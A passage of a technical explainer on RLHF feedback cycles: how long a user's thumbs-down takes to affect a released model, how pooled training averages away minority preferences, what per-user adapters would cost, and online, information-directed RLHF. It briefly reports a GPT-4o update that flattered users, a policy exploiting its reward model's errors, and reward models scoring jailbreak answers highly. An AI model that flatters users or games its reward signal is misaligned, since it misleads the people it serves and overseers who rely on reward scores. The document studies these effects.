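| 80% | 22 | 110 days | 10 seconds |
| 70% | 49 | 245 days | 21 seconds |
| 60% | 196 | 980 days | 85 seconds |
| 52% | 4,900 | 67 years | 35 minutes |

Real users may rate even less. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a Love reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. At that rate, it would take 27 years to detect a 60% preference from one user's reactions. Careless clicks would lengthen the wait further. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a 60% preference would look like 59%, and the number of comparisons needed to detect it would rise from 196 to 242.

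Pooling feedback from a million people reduces the wait from years to seconds, but it measures their average preference. The 5% threshold suits a change that affects everyone, but it is stricter than one user needs, because a system that shortens one person's replies by mistake can easily lengthen them again. A user can also type a request such as "shorter, please", which needs no votes.

### Stages that wait for each other

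Each stage of RLHF needs the output of another, so people cannot compare the new policy's replies until training has finished. Chaudhari and colleagues describe repeating this process as naturally expensive and time-consuming.

The stages can overlap. On *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, annotators label while training continues, and the reward model retrains after every 50 new labels. A simulated walking robot learned to do repeated front flips from 200 labels in all.

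Large language models make such frequent retraining expensive. Each iteration of reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter model took Han and colleagues one to two days on 256 high-end GPUs. At the earlier budget's rate of $2.50 per GPU-hour, one iteration would cost $15,000 to $31,000. Fifty labels from crowd workers would cost $65, so a developer would spend hundreds of times as much on learning from the labels as on buying them.

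Bai and colleagues call their training online, but they point out that this is an unusual use of the word, because they retrained a new model in each iteration instead of continuing to train the same one. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) say in *RLHF Workflow* that collecting new human feedback during training is usually infeasible for open-source developers, most of whose projects train offline. Their own recipe uses a preference model trained on public datasets in place of human raters.

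### Labelling contracts

Companies that sell labels also work in batches. According to Lambert, buyers must reserve annotators weeks in advance for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding. A developer who realises it would be better to wait for a newer model cannot always postpone the work, because the vendor has already planned its workforce.

A typical contract might deliver data every week for six weeks. The developer and the vendor use the first weeks to refine the instructions and expect to discard more of the data from those weeks. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the team may have to keep collecting comparisons of replies from a model it has little confidence in.

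Finding good labellers takes time too. Bai and colleagues noticed that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of their data. They reviewed these workers' conversations, listed the workers they wanted to keep and stayed in touch with them through a shared chat channel.

Developers can collect feedback from users without a contract, but it often passes through annotators anyway. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users' reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering, so the main reward signal came from trained annotators. Some judged replies in conversations sampled from real users, and others chatted with the characters.

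### How many examples a stable update needs

Training also needs batches because each step moves the weights along a gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and a gradient from a few examples is mostly noise. Averaging over $n$ independent examples divides the random error by $\sqrt{n}$. Meta used 512 comparisons per step to train the *Llama 2* reward models, which makes the error about 23 times smaller than with a single comparison. Han and colleagues used a batch size of 128 for policy training, which makes it about 11 times smaller.

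Mistaken clicks make single-example updates especially risky. The slope of the reward model's loss with respect to $\Delta$ has size $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one. Suppose the reward model already scores one reply two points above another. If a click agrees with this order, the slope has size 0.12 and the update widens the gap slightly. If the click is a mistake, the slope has size 0.88, more than seven times as large, and the update narrows the gap. In a large batch, the small effects of many correct clicks offset the large effect of the mistake.

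A narrow set of examples can also damage unrelated skills. Meta trained the third RLHF version of Llama 2 only on replies sampled from the second, and that version became worse at writing rhyming poems. The engineers fixed the problem by adding the best replies from all earlier versions to the training data.

Still, a million users who behaved like the one in the table would supply 512 ratings in under four minutes. The need for stable gradients explains why developers don't update a model after each click, but not why they wait several weeks.

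Rarer signals take longer to accumulate. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples, 10% of which had received a Love reaction. If each of these 100,000 reactions appeared only once in the data, they came from about 100 million messages.

### Tests before release

A new model then has to pass tests, which take about as long for a small change as for a large one, so a few large updates take less testing than many small ones. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's updates lists automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat; hands-on checks by experts; safety evaluations; and finally an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, combines them and then evaluates the combined model for release.

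A/B tests need a lot of traffic because most users give no feedback. Han and colleagues showed each of three models at least a million prompts. At a reaction rate of 0.1%, that yields about 1,000 Love reactions per model, and the difference between two such counts would typically vary by about 45 by chance. One of their models raised the rate by 9.7%, or about 97 reactions, roughly twice the chance variation. With a tenth of the traffic, the same improvement would have been smaller than the chance variation.

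Skipping these tests would save time but risk releasing a worse model to everyone. A worse model can still pass them, as happened in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

### One thumbs-down, from click to release

The table estimates how long a thumbs-down on the six-paragraph reply about laptops would take to affect a released model. No developer has published a full timetable, so several steps are assumptions.

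| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Record the click with the conversation | Seconds | Assumption |
| Wait for the collection period to end | 14 days | Assumption: a four-week period, with the click halfway through |
| Filter and sample the data | 3 days | Assumption |
| Have annotators compare replies (optional) | 42 days | Six-week contract (Lambert) |
| Train the reward model | 1 day | Assumption |
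| Train the policy | 2 days | Upper end of one to two days (Han and colleagues) |
| Run automated, expert and safety tests | 7 days | Assumption |
| Run an A/B test | 7 days | Meta's AI characters (Nie and colleagues) |
| Release to all users | 2 days | GPT-4o, 24–25 April 2025 (OpenAI) |

If the developer uses clicks directly as a training signal, the total is 36 days. Sending the conversation to annotators first raises it to 78 days. Training takes only three days in either case, so doubling its speed would bring the release forward by a day and a half. To make the cycle much faster, the developer also has to shorten the other steps, as the coding tool Cursor did to reach a cycle of about five hours.

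Much of the information in a click is lost before it reaches the reward model. Each example in Han and colleagues' data contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply and a yes-or-no label. The examples did not identify the user or explain the reaction. A reward model trained on such data could learn that users tend to dislike long replies to shopping questions, but not whether a particular user does.

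The click may also have no effect. Nie and colleagues had far too much traffic to train on all of it, so they discarded prompts that resembled others and limited each character to 3% of the sample. They built models to predict several kinds of reaction, including thumbs-down, but used only two of them to select training examples: one that predicted a thumbs-up and one that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. A thumbs-down would therefore not have influenced the selection directly.

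### How often models have changed

The average interval between updates for the chat models in the table below ranges from one week to about ten weeks, but the shortest intervals involved paid labellers, not the public. Anthropic reported in 2022 that it sent weekly model updates to crowdworkers. Meta received comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new comparisons, but does not give their length.

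| Model | Period | Updates | Average interval | Who used each version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research assistant (Bai and colleagues) | Reported in 2022 | Roughly weekly for about five weeks | 1 week | Crowdworkers |
| *Llama 2* | Reported in 2023 | Five versions, 14 batches of data | About 3 weeks, if all batches were weekly | Annotators |
| Meta's AI characters (Nie and colleagues) | January 2024 to September 2025 | 15 versions | About 6 weeks | Internal testers for seven versions, then the public for eight |
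| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (OpenAI) | May 2024 to May 2025 | Five major updates | About 10 weeks | The public |
| ChatGPT's everyday model (OpenAI's release notes) | February to May 2026 | Four listed style changes | About 5 weeks | The public |

The public intervals of five to ten weeks are in line with the estimate of 36 to 78 days for one click. The match is only rough because a developer can collect data for one version while testing another, and a new version may not include the latest feedback.

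Frequent updating also does not guarantee steady progress. Only seven of the eight models that Meta released to the public increased both the number of people using its characters and how much they used them, compared with the baseline in the A/B test.

### What delay does to the data

The model changes between batches of feedback. Suppose people compare four- and six-paragraph replies to the laptop question and usually prefer the shorter one. The reward model may learn that shorter is better. After training, the policy writes replies of two or three sentences, but the reward model was never trained on comparisons between replies that short, so it may give its highest score to a single word.

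Because of this kind of drift, Meta collected new comparisons before each round of Llama 2 training. Its engineers warned that a reward model can become too specialised in older replies to judge new ones accurately.

When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. This produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training, not just beforehand.

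For dialogue, the best evidence comes from an experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two models on the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One set came entirely from their earliest model, while the other came in equal parts from that model, an improved version and the latest versions trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. Since dataset size and training settings were the same, the newer replies are the most likely explanation, though the experiment covered only helpfulness.

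In the same project, the final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time for replies from the earliest model, but only 67% for replies from the latest ones. Old data cannot fully explain this gap, because the reward model had trained on both kinds of replies. Two good replies are also harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

Old feedback can still be reliable. Han and colleagues used their reward model to score ten versions of Meta's chatbot on a fixed set of prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that the versions produced in A/B tests. But Meta had not trained these versions to attract Love reactions, so they had not learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Bai and colleagues trained a policy against one reward model and checked it with a second, trained on separate comparisons. The two models' scores agreed until about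 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores were higher, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's errors.

Waiting for more comparisons reduces the noise, but more of them will then describe replies that the model no longer gives. If a click takes 78 days to have an effect and a new version appears every six weeks, the model that gave the disliked reply will be almost two versions old by then.

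Meta handled the conflict differently at each stage of Llama 3's training, using all the comparisons collected so far for the reward model but only the latest batches for DPO. For its AI characters, Meta rebuilt one part of the training data with every update, using recent conversations and the replies that its reward models scored highest.

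## What an individual user loses to pooling and delay

A user who types "shorter, please" and gets another long answer the next day may have run into any of three problems. Training combines everyone's feedback, so other users' preferences can outweigh this user's. One person rarely gives enough feedback for a developer to learn that person's preferences. And an update that reflects the remark arrives weeks later. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) mentions all three as reasons why current methods adapt poorly. A faster training cycle would reduce the delay but leave the other two problems unsolved.

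| Loss | Cause | Does a faster cycle cure it? | Remedies, by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | One model learns from everyone's votes | No | Adapting through the conversation and stored memory |
| Too little data per person | Most users rate few replies | No | Learning one user's preferences while the model stays fixed; Updating the model's weights from its own users' replies |
| Lateness | Collection, training and testing take weeks | Yes | Running the training cycle faster |

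### How averaging settles a disagreement

Suppose that 70% of users always prefer a long answer to some kind of question and 30% always prefer a short one. The developer collects a million comparisons and records the prompt, the two replies and the choice, but not who made it. The Bradley-Terry model turns the vote into a difference between scores:

$$r(\text{long}) - r(\text{short}) = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

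As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reference model writes long and short answers equally often and the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.1, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/0.1} \approx 4{,}784$$

The model now answers at length 99.98% of the time. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

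A heavier KL penalty would bring back short answers, but it wouldn't match them to the users who prefer them. With $\beta = 1$, the model would write long answers 70% of the time and short ones 30% of the time, whoever was asking. Only 58% of replies would suit the user (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70% if everyone got a long answer. Giving nearly everyone a long answer is therefore the better policy, given what the developer recorded. It still gives some users the wrong length because the data don't identify who is asking.

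Ten more votes for short answers would lower the score difference from 0.84730 to 0.84726, and the model would write a short answer once in 4,783 replies instead of once in 4,785. With hourly training, this change would take effect within an hour. Users would have to cast another 400,000 votes for short answers to make the two lengths equally likely.

Averaging in one round can also keep the minority's preference out of the next round's data, because users can't choose a kind of reply they aren't shown. If the developer samples two replies from the trained policy and asks a user to choose, only about one pair in 2,400 will contain both a long and a short answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem with people's values in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among replies that reflected different values,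 and the choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts, sets of four replies from one model included a reply reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%.

### Hidden differences between raters

The identity of the person choosing is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context: anything that affects a judgement but does not reach the reward model. Other examples are the date and the instructions that a labeller followed. They write the value of reply $a$ as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context. The data show only how often $a$ beats $b$ across all values of $z$:

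$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big]$$

with ties counted as half. Given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, they prove, the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by its average rate of wins against the alternatives.

Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of the students come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose, for illustration, that mentioning the grants makes an answer one unit less valuable to each high-income student and ten units more valuable to each low-income student. If 80% of students are high-income, mentioning the grants raises the average value by 1.2 units, but students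 would vote against it 80 to 20.

The outcome also depends on which replies labellers compare. Suppose 60% of users like long replies best, then medium, then short, while the other 40% like medium best, then short, then long. If labellers compare only long and medium replies, long wins 60% of the time. If the developer adds short replies, long still wins 60% of its comparisons, but medium now wins 70%, because everyone prefers it to short. The reward model will therefore score medium replies highest, although most users like long ones best. Medium may be a sensible compromise, but it won because the developer added short replies to the comparisons, not because anyone weighed users' interests.

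Pooling does no such harm when the hidden differences amount to random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks replies by their average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent variation to every reply. That might describe careless clicks, but it doesn't describe lasting differences in taste.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the pooled reward model as fitting a "mythical" user and compares the average value it delivers to users with the best achievable average. In its analysis, each user has a personal Bradley-Terry model, with values between 0 and 1 multiplied by a constant $k$. At $k = 5$, a user picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 more than 99% of the time. Even so, if each user supplies only one comparison, every training method delivers at most 39% of the best average for some population,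 no matter how many users there are. The potential loss from RLHF with a KL constraint grows exponentially with $k$, while that of the best known method grows linearly. These are worst cases and don't predict the loss for an ordinary group of users.

A developer cannot even tell from pooled votes whether anyone is losing out. The 70/30 split above could come from two groups with fixed, opposite preferences, or from a population in which everyone picks the long answer 70% of the time and nobody's taste is neglected. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices from unlabelled raters cannot reveal the underlying groups. Recording who voted would separate the two cases if raters saw the same pair more than once, because people with fixed preferences would always repeat their choice, while the others would repeat it only 58% of the time.

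Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which reveals some disagreements by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, where labellers had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on helpfulness alone, 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% when the two were mixed without marking which was which. A developer can use the method to find replies that divide people, but not to identify which user is on which side.

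### How much real users differ

The best evidence of disagreement about style comes from Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a model of users' tastes to about 115,000 votes. The average user slightly liked emoji and tables, but an estimated 46% of users disliked emoji and 42% disliked tables. They treated each vote as coming from a different person, so some of this variation may come from the same people wanting different styles for different questions.

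Estimates of the share of users who prefer shorter replies vary widely. Fradkin and colleagues put it at 9%, holding accuracy and other features fixed, while Jin and colleagues put it at 36% for WildChat users. People may want longer answers when judging two models than when trying to get something done. The 30% in the worked example falls between these estimates.

People also differ about content. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants born in 75 countries rated the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100 and then talked to 21 models. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with most people close to the average. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and the ratings varied widely.

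Users seem to lose a real but moderate amount when everyone shares one model. Fradkin and colleagues simulated users with the estimated tastes and let a system choose among replies from ten models. When the system knew only the prompt, users preferred its choice to the best single model's reply 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When it also knew the user's tastes, this rose to 65%. Choosing among ten replies from that single model, with the user's tastes known, gave about two-thirds as much gain in value. Choosing better among replies the model can already write could therefore recover much of what averaging loses. The gains could be smaller in practice, since the simulated users never changed their minds and no people voted on the results.

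### Too little data about one person

Recording who cast each vote solves the averaging problem only if each person votes enough. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, found that 115 of the 13,383 users in an Arena dataset had compared models at least 25 times. They ranked up to 20 models for each of these 115 users and compared each ranking with the one for everyone. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, which would mean that the common ranking is almost no guide to a typical user's preferences. With Elo ratings, it was 0.43.

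The gap between these figures, which come from the same votes, suggests that much of the apparent disagreement is noise. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and the average user in the study submitted 59 distinct queries. A ranking based on so few votes would differ from the common one even if all users had the same tastes.

People also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days and chose the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called a reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If each choice independently matches a person's lasting preference with probability $q$, then $q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.68$, so $q$ is 80%. At the rating rate assumed earlier, it takes 110 days to confirm one preference that the user's choices match 80% of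 the time, and a user whose taste varies by topic has several preferences to confirm.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that when tastes differ, one user's comparisons need not be useful for learning another's. They do help if tastes follow common patterns, because a few comparisons can then show which pattern a user fits. In the simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, a system given the distribution of tastes across the population needed 40 choices from a user to capture 58% of the benefit of knowing that user's tastes exactly. Even paid participants don't always supply that many. The median was 19 comparisons per person in PRISM and 67 in the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released.

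Updating the model more often does not increase the number of ratings each user gives. If a user rates one reply every five days, 119 out of 120 hourly updates will contain no rating from that user.

### What separate weights for each user would cost

Giving each user a private set of weights would stop other people's votes from overriding that user's. A full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, so a million copies would take 16,000 TB. An adapter is much smaller. The usual kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix of size $d_1 \times d_2$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices with $r(d_1 + d_2)$ parameters in total, where $r$ is the adapter's rank.

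In Llama 3.1 8B, a typical model of its size, one attention matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and has 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix has 16 × 8,192, or about 131,000, weights. Adapters for all seven large matrices in each of the 32 layers have about 42 million weights in total, which take up 84 MB at two bytes each. Storing a separate set of adapters for each of a million users would take 84 TB.

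At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, that storage would cost about $1,700 a month, or less than a fifth of a cent per user. Getting the right adapter to the right processor is harder. An 80 GB GPU that holds the 16 GB model has room for at most about 760 such adapters, with no space left for the conversations. Yu, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *PLoRA* that serving 1,000 adapters on a 13-billion-parameter model takes over 1.3 TB, though in the workload for which they itemize memory use, stored conversation data takes more than three times as much memory as the adapters.

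Serving systems therefore keep most adapters in the computer's main memory and copy each one to the GPU when its user sends a message. This adds a short delay, which *Predictive-LoRA* (2025) puts at 28 to 45 milliseconds for a rank-64 adapter of over 100 MB. A million users who each send 20 messages a day would send an average of 231 messages a second, and copying an 84 MB adapter for every message would move about 19 GB a second. By Yu and colleagues' figures, one current connection between main memory and a GPU can carry 64 GB a second, and a service of this size would have many GPUs.

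Systems that serve large numbers of adapters already work in tests. *Scute* (2026) describes one that served 1,024 adapters of a few megabytes each from a single workstation GPU. At eight requests a second, it met its response-time target on 82% of requests, compared with 9% for standard software using larger LoRA adapters. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that placing adapters according to their rank and demand reduced the number of GPUs needed by up to 50%. Part of that reduction depends on some adapters being used much more than others, which may be less true when each belongs to one person.

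Researchers have also found ways to store far less than 84 MB. *SPRInG* (2026) uses a rank-8 adapter of about 6.2 MB and describes this as practical at scale. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) trains a prefix of about 32,000 numbers for each user, which the model processes before the prompt, but also caches up to 8.2 MB of each user's history. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) writes facts about a user into a few rows of a lookup table, which works only in models built with such a table. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) shares nearly all the added weights among users and fits only eight numbers for each person.

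| What the developer stores for each user | Size per user | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model | 16 GB | 16,000 TB |
| Rank-16 adapter for that model | 84 MB | 84 TB |
| Rank-8 adapter (*SPRInG*) | 6.2 MB | 6.2 TB |
| Table rows (Li) | 88 KB | 88 GB |
| Prefix, without cached history (*Beyond Retrieval*) | 64 KB | 64 GB |
| Eight numbers (Sui and colleagues) | 16 bytes | 16 MB |

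Sui and colleagues got better results with eight numbers than with private adapters of 4.19 million parameters on all six of their tasks, which covered classification, rating prediction and text generation but not open conversation. They also found that private adapters have a lot in common. Thirty-two directions learned from some users' adapters accounted for 54–68% of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with less than 1% for random directions.

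Sharing works so well because each user supplies so little data. A user who rates one reply every five days supplies 73 ratings a year, far too few to determine 42 million parameters. Training private weights can also have side effects. When Li trained adapters on facts about 20 synthetic users, the error of a small base model on unrelated text more than tripled on average. In models already trained to follow instructions, the adapters usually improved answers that drew on the facts indirectly, but made them worse for up to 20% of users. Finding enough data to train private weights and checking each result are therefore harder problems than storing the weights.

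### Which preferences should stay common

Averaging is a loss only where users can reasonably want different things, such as length, format and tone. Accuracy is not one of these. Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy mattered more than any other feature to the average Arena user, but that 16% of users gave it no weight. Some of them may have missed the errors, and the AI judge that scored accuracy may have made mistakes. A system that learned only from these users' votes would not be rewarded for giving them correct answers. The simulated system that matched replies to individual tastes chose models with an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for the best single model. A safer design would hold every reply to the same standard of accuracy and use personal taste to choose among those that meet it.

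Safety should stay common to all users for a different reason, which is that harmful replies can hurt people other than the user who asked for them. A user who wants help with a crime will rate a refusal badly, and a model that adapted to that rating would be worse for everyone else. But a common safety standard needs its own score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, and the one trained on harmlessness did so 4% of the time. For a model trained on both kinds of data, without labels to distinguish them, the rate was 25%. Using the low end of the predicted range of scores reduced that rate to 13%, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

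Differences in values are the difficult case for pooling. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. The two replies are equally accurate and safe, so there is little reason to let the majority's preference decide which one everyone gets.

Pooled training also serves the minority better than the 70/30 example suggests, because it teaches the model to write shorter replies on request. The example assumes the user says nothing about length. If the prompt includes "shorter, please", even raters who like long answers will usually judge the short reply better. If 95% of them do, the score difference is $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ in favour of the short reply, and with the same $\beta$ the policy will almost always write one.

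Users can recover much of what averaging loses by stating their preferences. When Fradkin and colleagues described a simulated user's tastes in the prompt, the best single model's new reply beat its original one 68% of the time, slightly more than the 65% for choosing among ten models. Links in the replies accounted for 42% of the gain over a fresh reply without the description, so the result depends heavily on one feature. The simulation also described each user's tastes completely, which real users may be unable to do. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities participants called important in the survey and the reasons they later gave for preferring particular replies. A system can learn unstated preferences only from what users do, and most users provide very little of that data.

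## Running the training cycle faster

By the earlier estimate, a thumbs-down takes 36 to 78 days to affect a released model. A developer can shorten this wait by learning more from each label, updating the model as labels arrive, or overlapping the stages of training. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested frequent updates and better-chosen comparisons in simulation. Cursor, a coding tool, has run a five-hour cycle with real users.

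### Offline, periodic and online RLHF

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of running RLHF on the same prompts with the same starting model. All four collect choices between two replies in batches of 64. They differ in which version of the policy writes the replies and when the weights change.

| Procedure | Which policy writes the replies | When the reward model and policy change |
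|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic | The policy from the latest retraining | After every 400 batches, starting again from the original weights |
| Online | The current policy | After every batch, continuing from the current weights |
| Information-directed | The current policy, with an algorithm choosing which replies to compare | After every batch, continuing from the current weights |

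By these definitions, the training that Bai and colleagues called online was periodic.

Periodic RLHF gives more up-to-date replies than offline RLHF but repeats a lot of work. In this experiment, it retrained the models every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, using all the choices collected so far. Over 200,000 choices, eight retrainings process a total of about 917,000 choices, 4.6 times as many as training once. Halving the period would nearly double the work. Online RLHF avoids this repetition by adjusting the existing models instead of replacing them.

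### How an online update works

For each of the 64 prompts in a batch, the policy writes 16 replies, and the rater compares two of them. The reward model takes one training step on the 64 choices. The policy then learns from two pairs of replies per prompt: the pair the rater saw, and the replies the reward model now scores highest and lowest. The policy also writes 16 replies to each of 64 more prompts and learns from the reward model's scores for those, without new labels.

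For a pair made up of $y$ and $y'$, the change to the policy's weights is

$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p_\phi(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta \sum_{\ell} \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<\ell})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<\ell})\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes $y$ more probable, and the bracket in front of it sets how far to move. If the reward model gives $y$ a 70% chance of winning, the bracket equals 0.2 plus the small constant $\epsilon$, so $y$ becomes more probable. The algorithm also uses each pair in reverse order, which makes the bracket −0.2 plus $\epsilon$ and the weaker reply less probable.

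The second term is a KL penalty, summed over the tokens of the reply. The reference model's weights, $\bar\theta$, are a moving average of the policy's past weights. The penalty therefore discourages sudden changes but lets the policy move far from its starting point over many batches.

Asghari and colleagues call $\epsilon$ an affirmative nudge. Earlier online algorithms improved for a number of batches and then collapsed, and adding this small positive constant prevented the collapse. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the two signals above would be 0.21 and −0.19, so training would raise the better reply's probability slightly more strongly than it lowered the other's. One plausible reason this helps is that lowering one reply's probability does not control where the freed probability goes, and some may go to replies worse than either of the two. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the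 learning rate also limited the damage, but both gave lower win rates than the nudge.

The reward model was also necessary. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from the choices, as DPO does, it performed somewhat better than with offline RLHF but much worse than with their online method.

### Choosing the most informative pair

Sixteen replies form 120 possible pairs, and a rater's choice provides more information for training the reward model on some pairs than on others. The information-directed procedure searches for the pair for which the reward model's prediction is most uncertain.

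To measure this, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small scoring networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each one combines a network that learns from the choices with a random network that never changes. The random parts make the 100 predictions differ at first, and training brings them closer together on the kinds of replies that raters have already compared. With $z$ for the number of the network, the procedure selects

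$$(y_*, y'_*) = \arg\max_{y,\,y'}\; \mathrm{Var}_z\big[p_\phi(y \succ y' \mid x, z)\big]$$

The variance distinguishes two situations with the same average. If all 100 networks give the first reply a 50% chance, the variance is zero, and the replies are probably about equally good. If 50 networks give it 90% and the other 50 give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and the rater's choice will be evidence against half of the networks.

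One prompt in the experiment asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

### Results and limits of the experiment

The starting model was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. The 200,000 training prompts covered subjects such as writing, coding, summarising and mathematics, and each appeared once. Asghari and colleagues used 1,000 other prompts to measure how often a rater would prefer the trained model's reply to the starting model's.

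Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. It did so in about 313 batches, before the periodic version would have retrained for the first time. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier active exploration methods had reduced the number of labels by a factor of two to five.

Using 180,000 fewer labels would save $234,000 at the crowd-worker price of $1.30 per label. The procedure needs more computing per label because it generates 32 replies for each choice, but 640,000 replies would cost only about $800 at the rates in the earlier budget.

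The experiment replaced human raters with a reward model that Google had built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The model turned its two scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and picked a winner at random with that probability. Its errors therefore had exactly the form that the learning algorithm assumes, but people's errors may not. The same simulated rater also judged the final models, so the results do not show that people would prefer them. Because there was only one rater, the experiment left out disagreement between users.

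A simulated rater also answers immediately. Real labellers would have to be available throughout training, because each batch of replies depends on the choices made in the previous batch. If 64 labellers worked in parallel and each comparison took five minutes, 313 batches would take about 26 hours to label. That is feasible, but it does not fit a contract under which data arrives once a week.

The experiment covered only single replies, so it did not use a user's follow-up requests, such as "shorter, please". Asghari and colleagues leave multi-turn dialogue to future research.

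They also project that a million choices with their method would match a billion with offline RLHF, a 1,000-fold gain. This figure is an extrapolation. For each method, they fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ choices, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for that method. Setting the two win rates equal shows that the number of offline choices needed grows as $n^{k}$, where $k$ is the exploration method's $b$ divided by the offline method's. Going from 20,000 choices matching 200,000 to a million matching a billion implies that $k$ is about 2.2. If $k$ were 1.9 instead, the gain at a million choices would be about 340-fold. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment used. The tenfold gain is a measurement, although in simulation, and is the better figure to plan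 with.

### Does active choice help elsewhere?

Other studies disagree about the value of choosing comparisons. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, also found that well-chosen queries reduced the feedback needed, but it improved the reward model and left the language model unchanged.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random with active selection of pairs for online DPO, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and found almost no benefit from active selection. It did not consistently raise win rates, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, during training for harmlessness. Random selection lowered that model's average score on standard benchmarks by 10 to 12 percentage points because some runs collapsed, while active selection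 left the score almost unchanged.

This result contradicts the Google DeepMind experiment less directly than it seems to, because the methods differed. Oh and colleagues had neither a separate reward model trained on the choices nor an ensemble to measure such a model's uncertainty. Their method picked prompts on which the policy's replies were least predictable, and then pairs of replies with a large difference in implied score.

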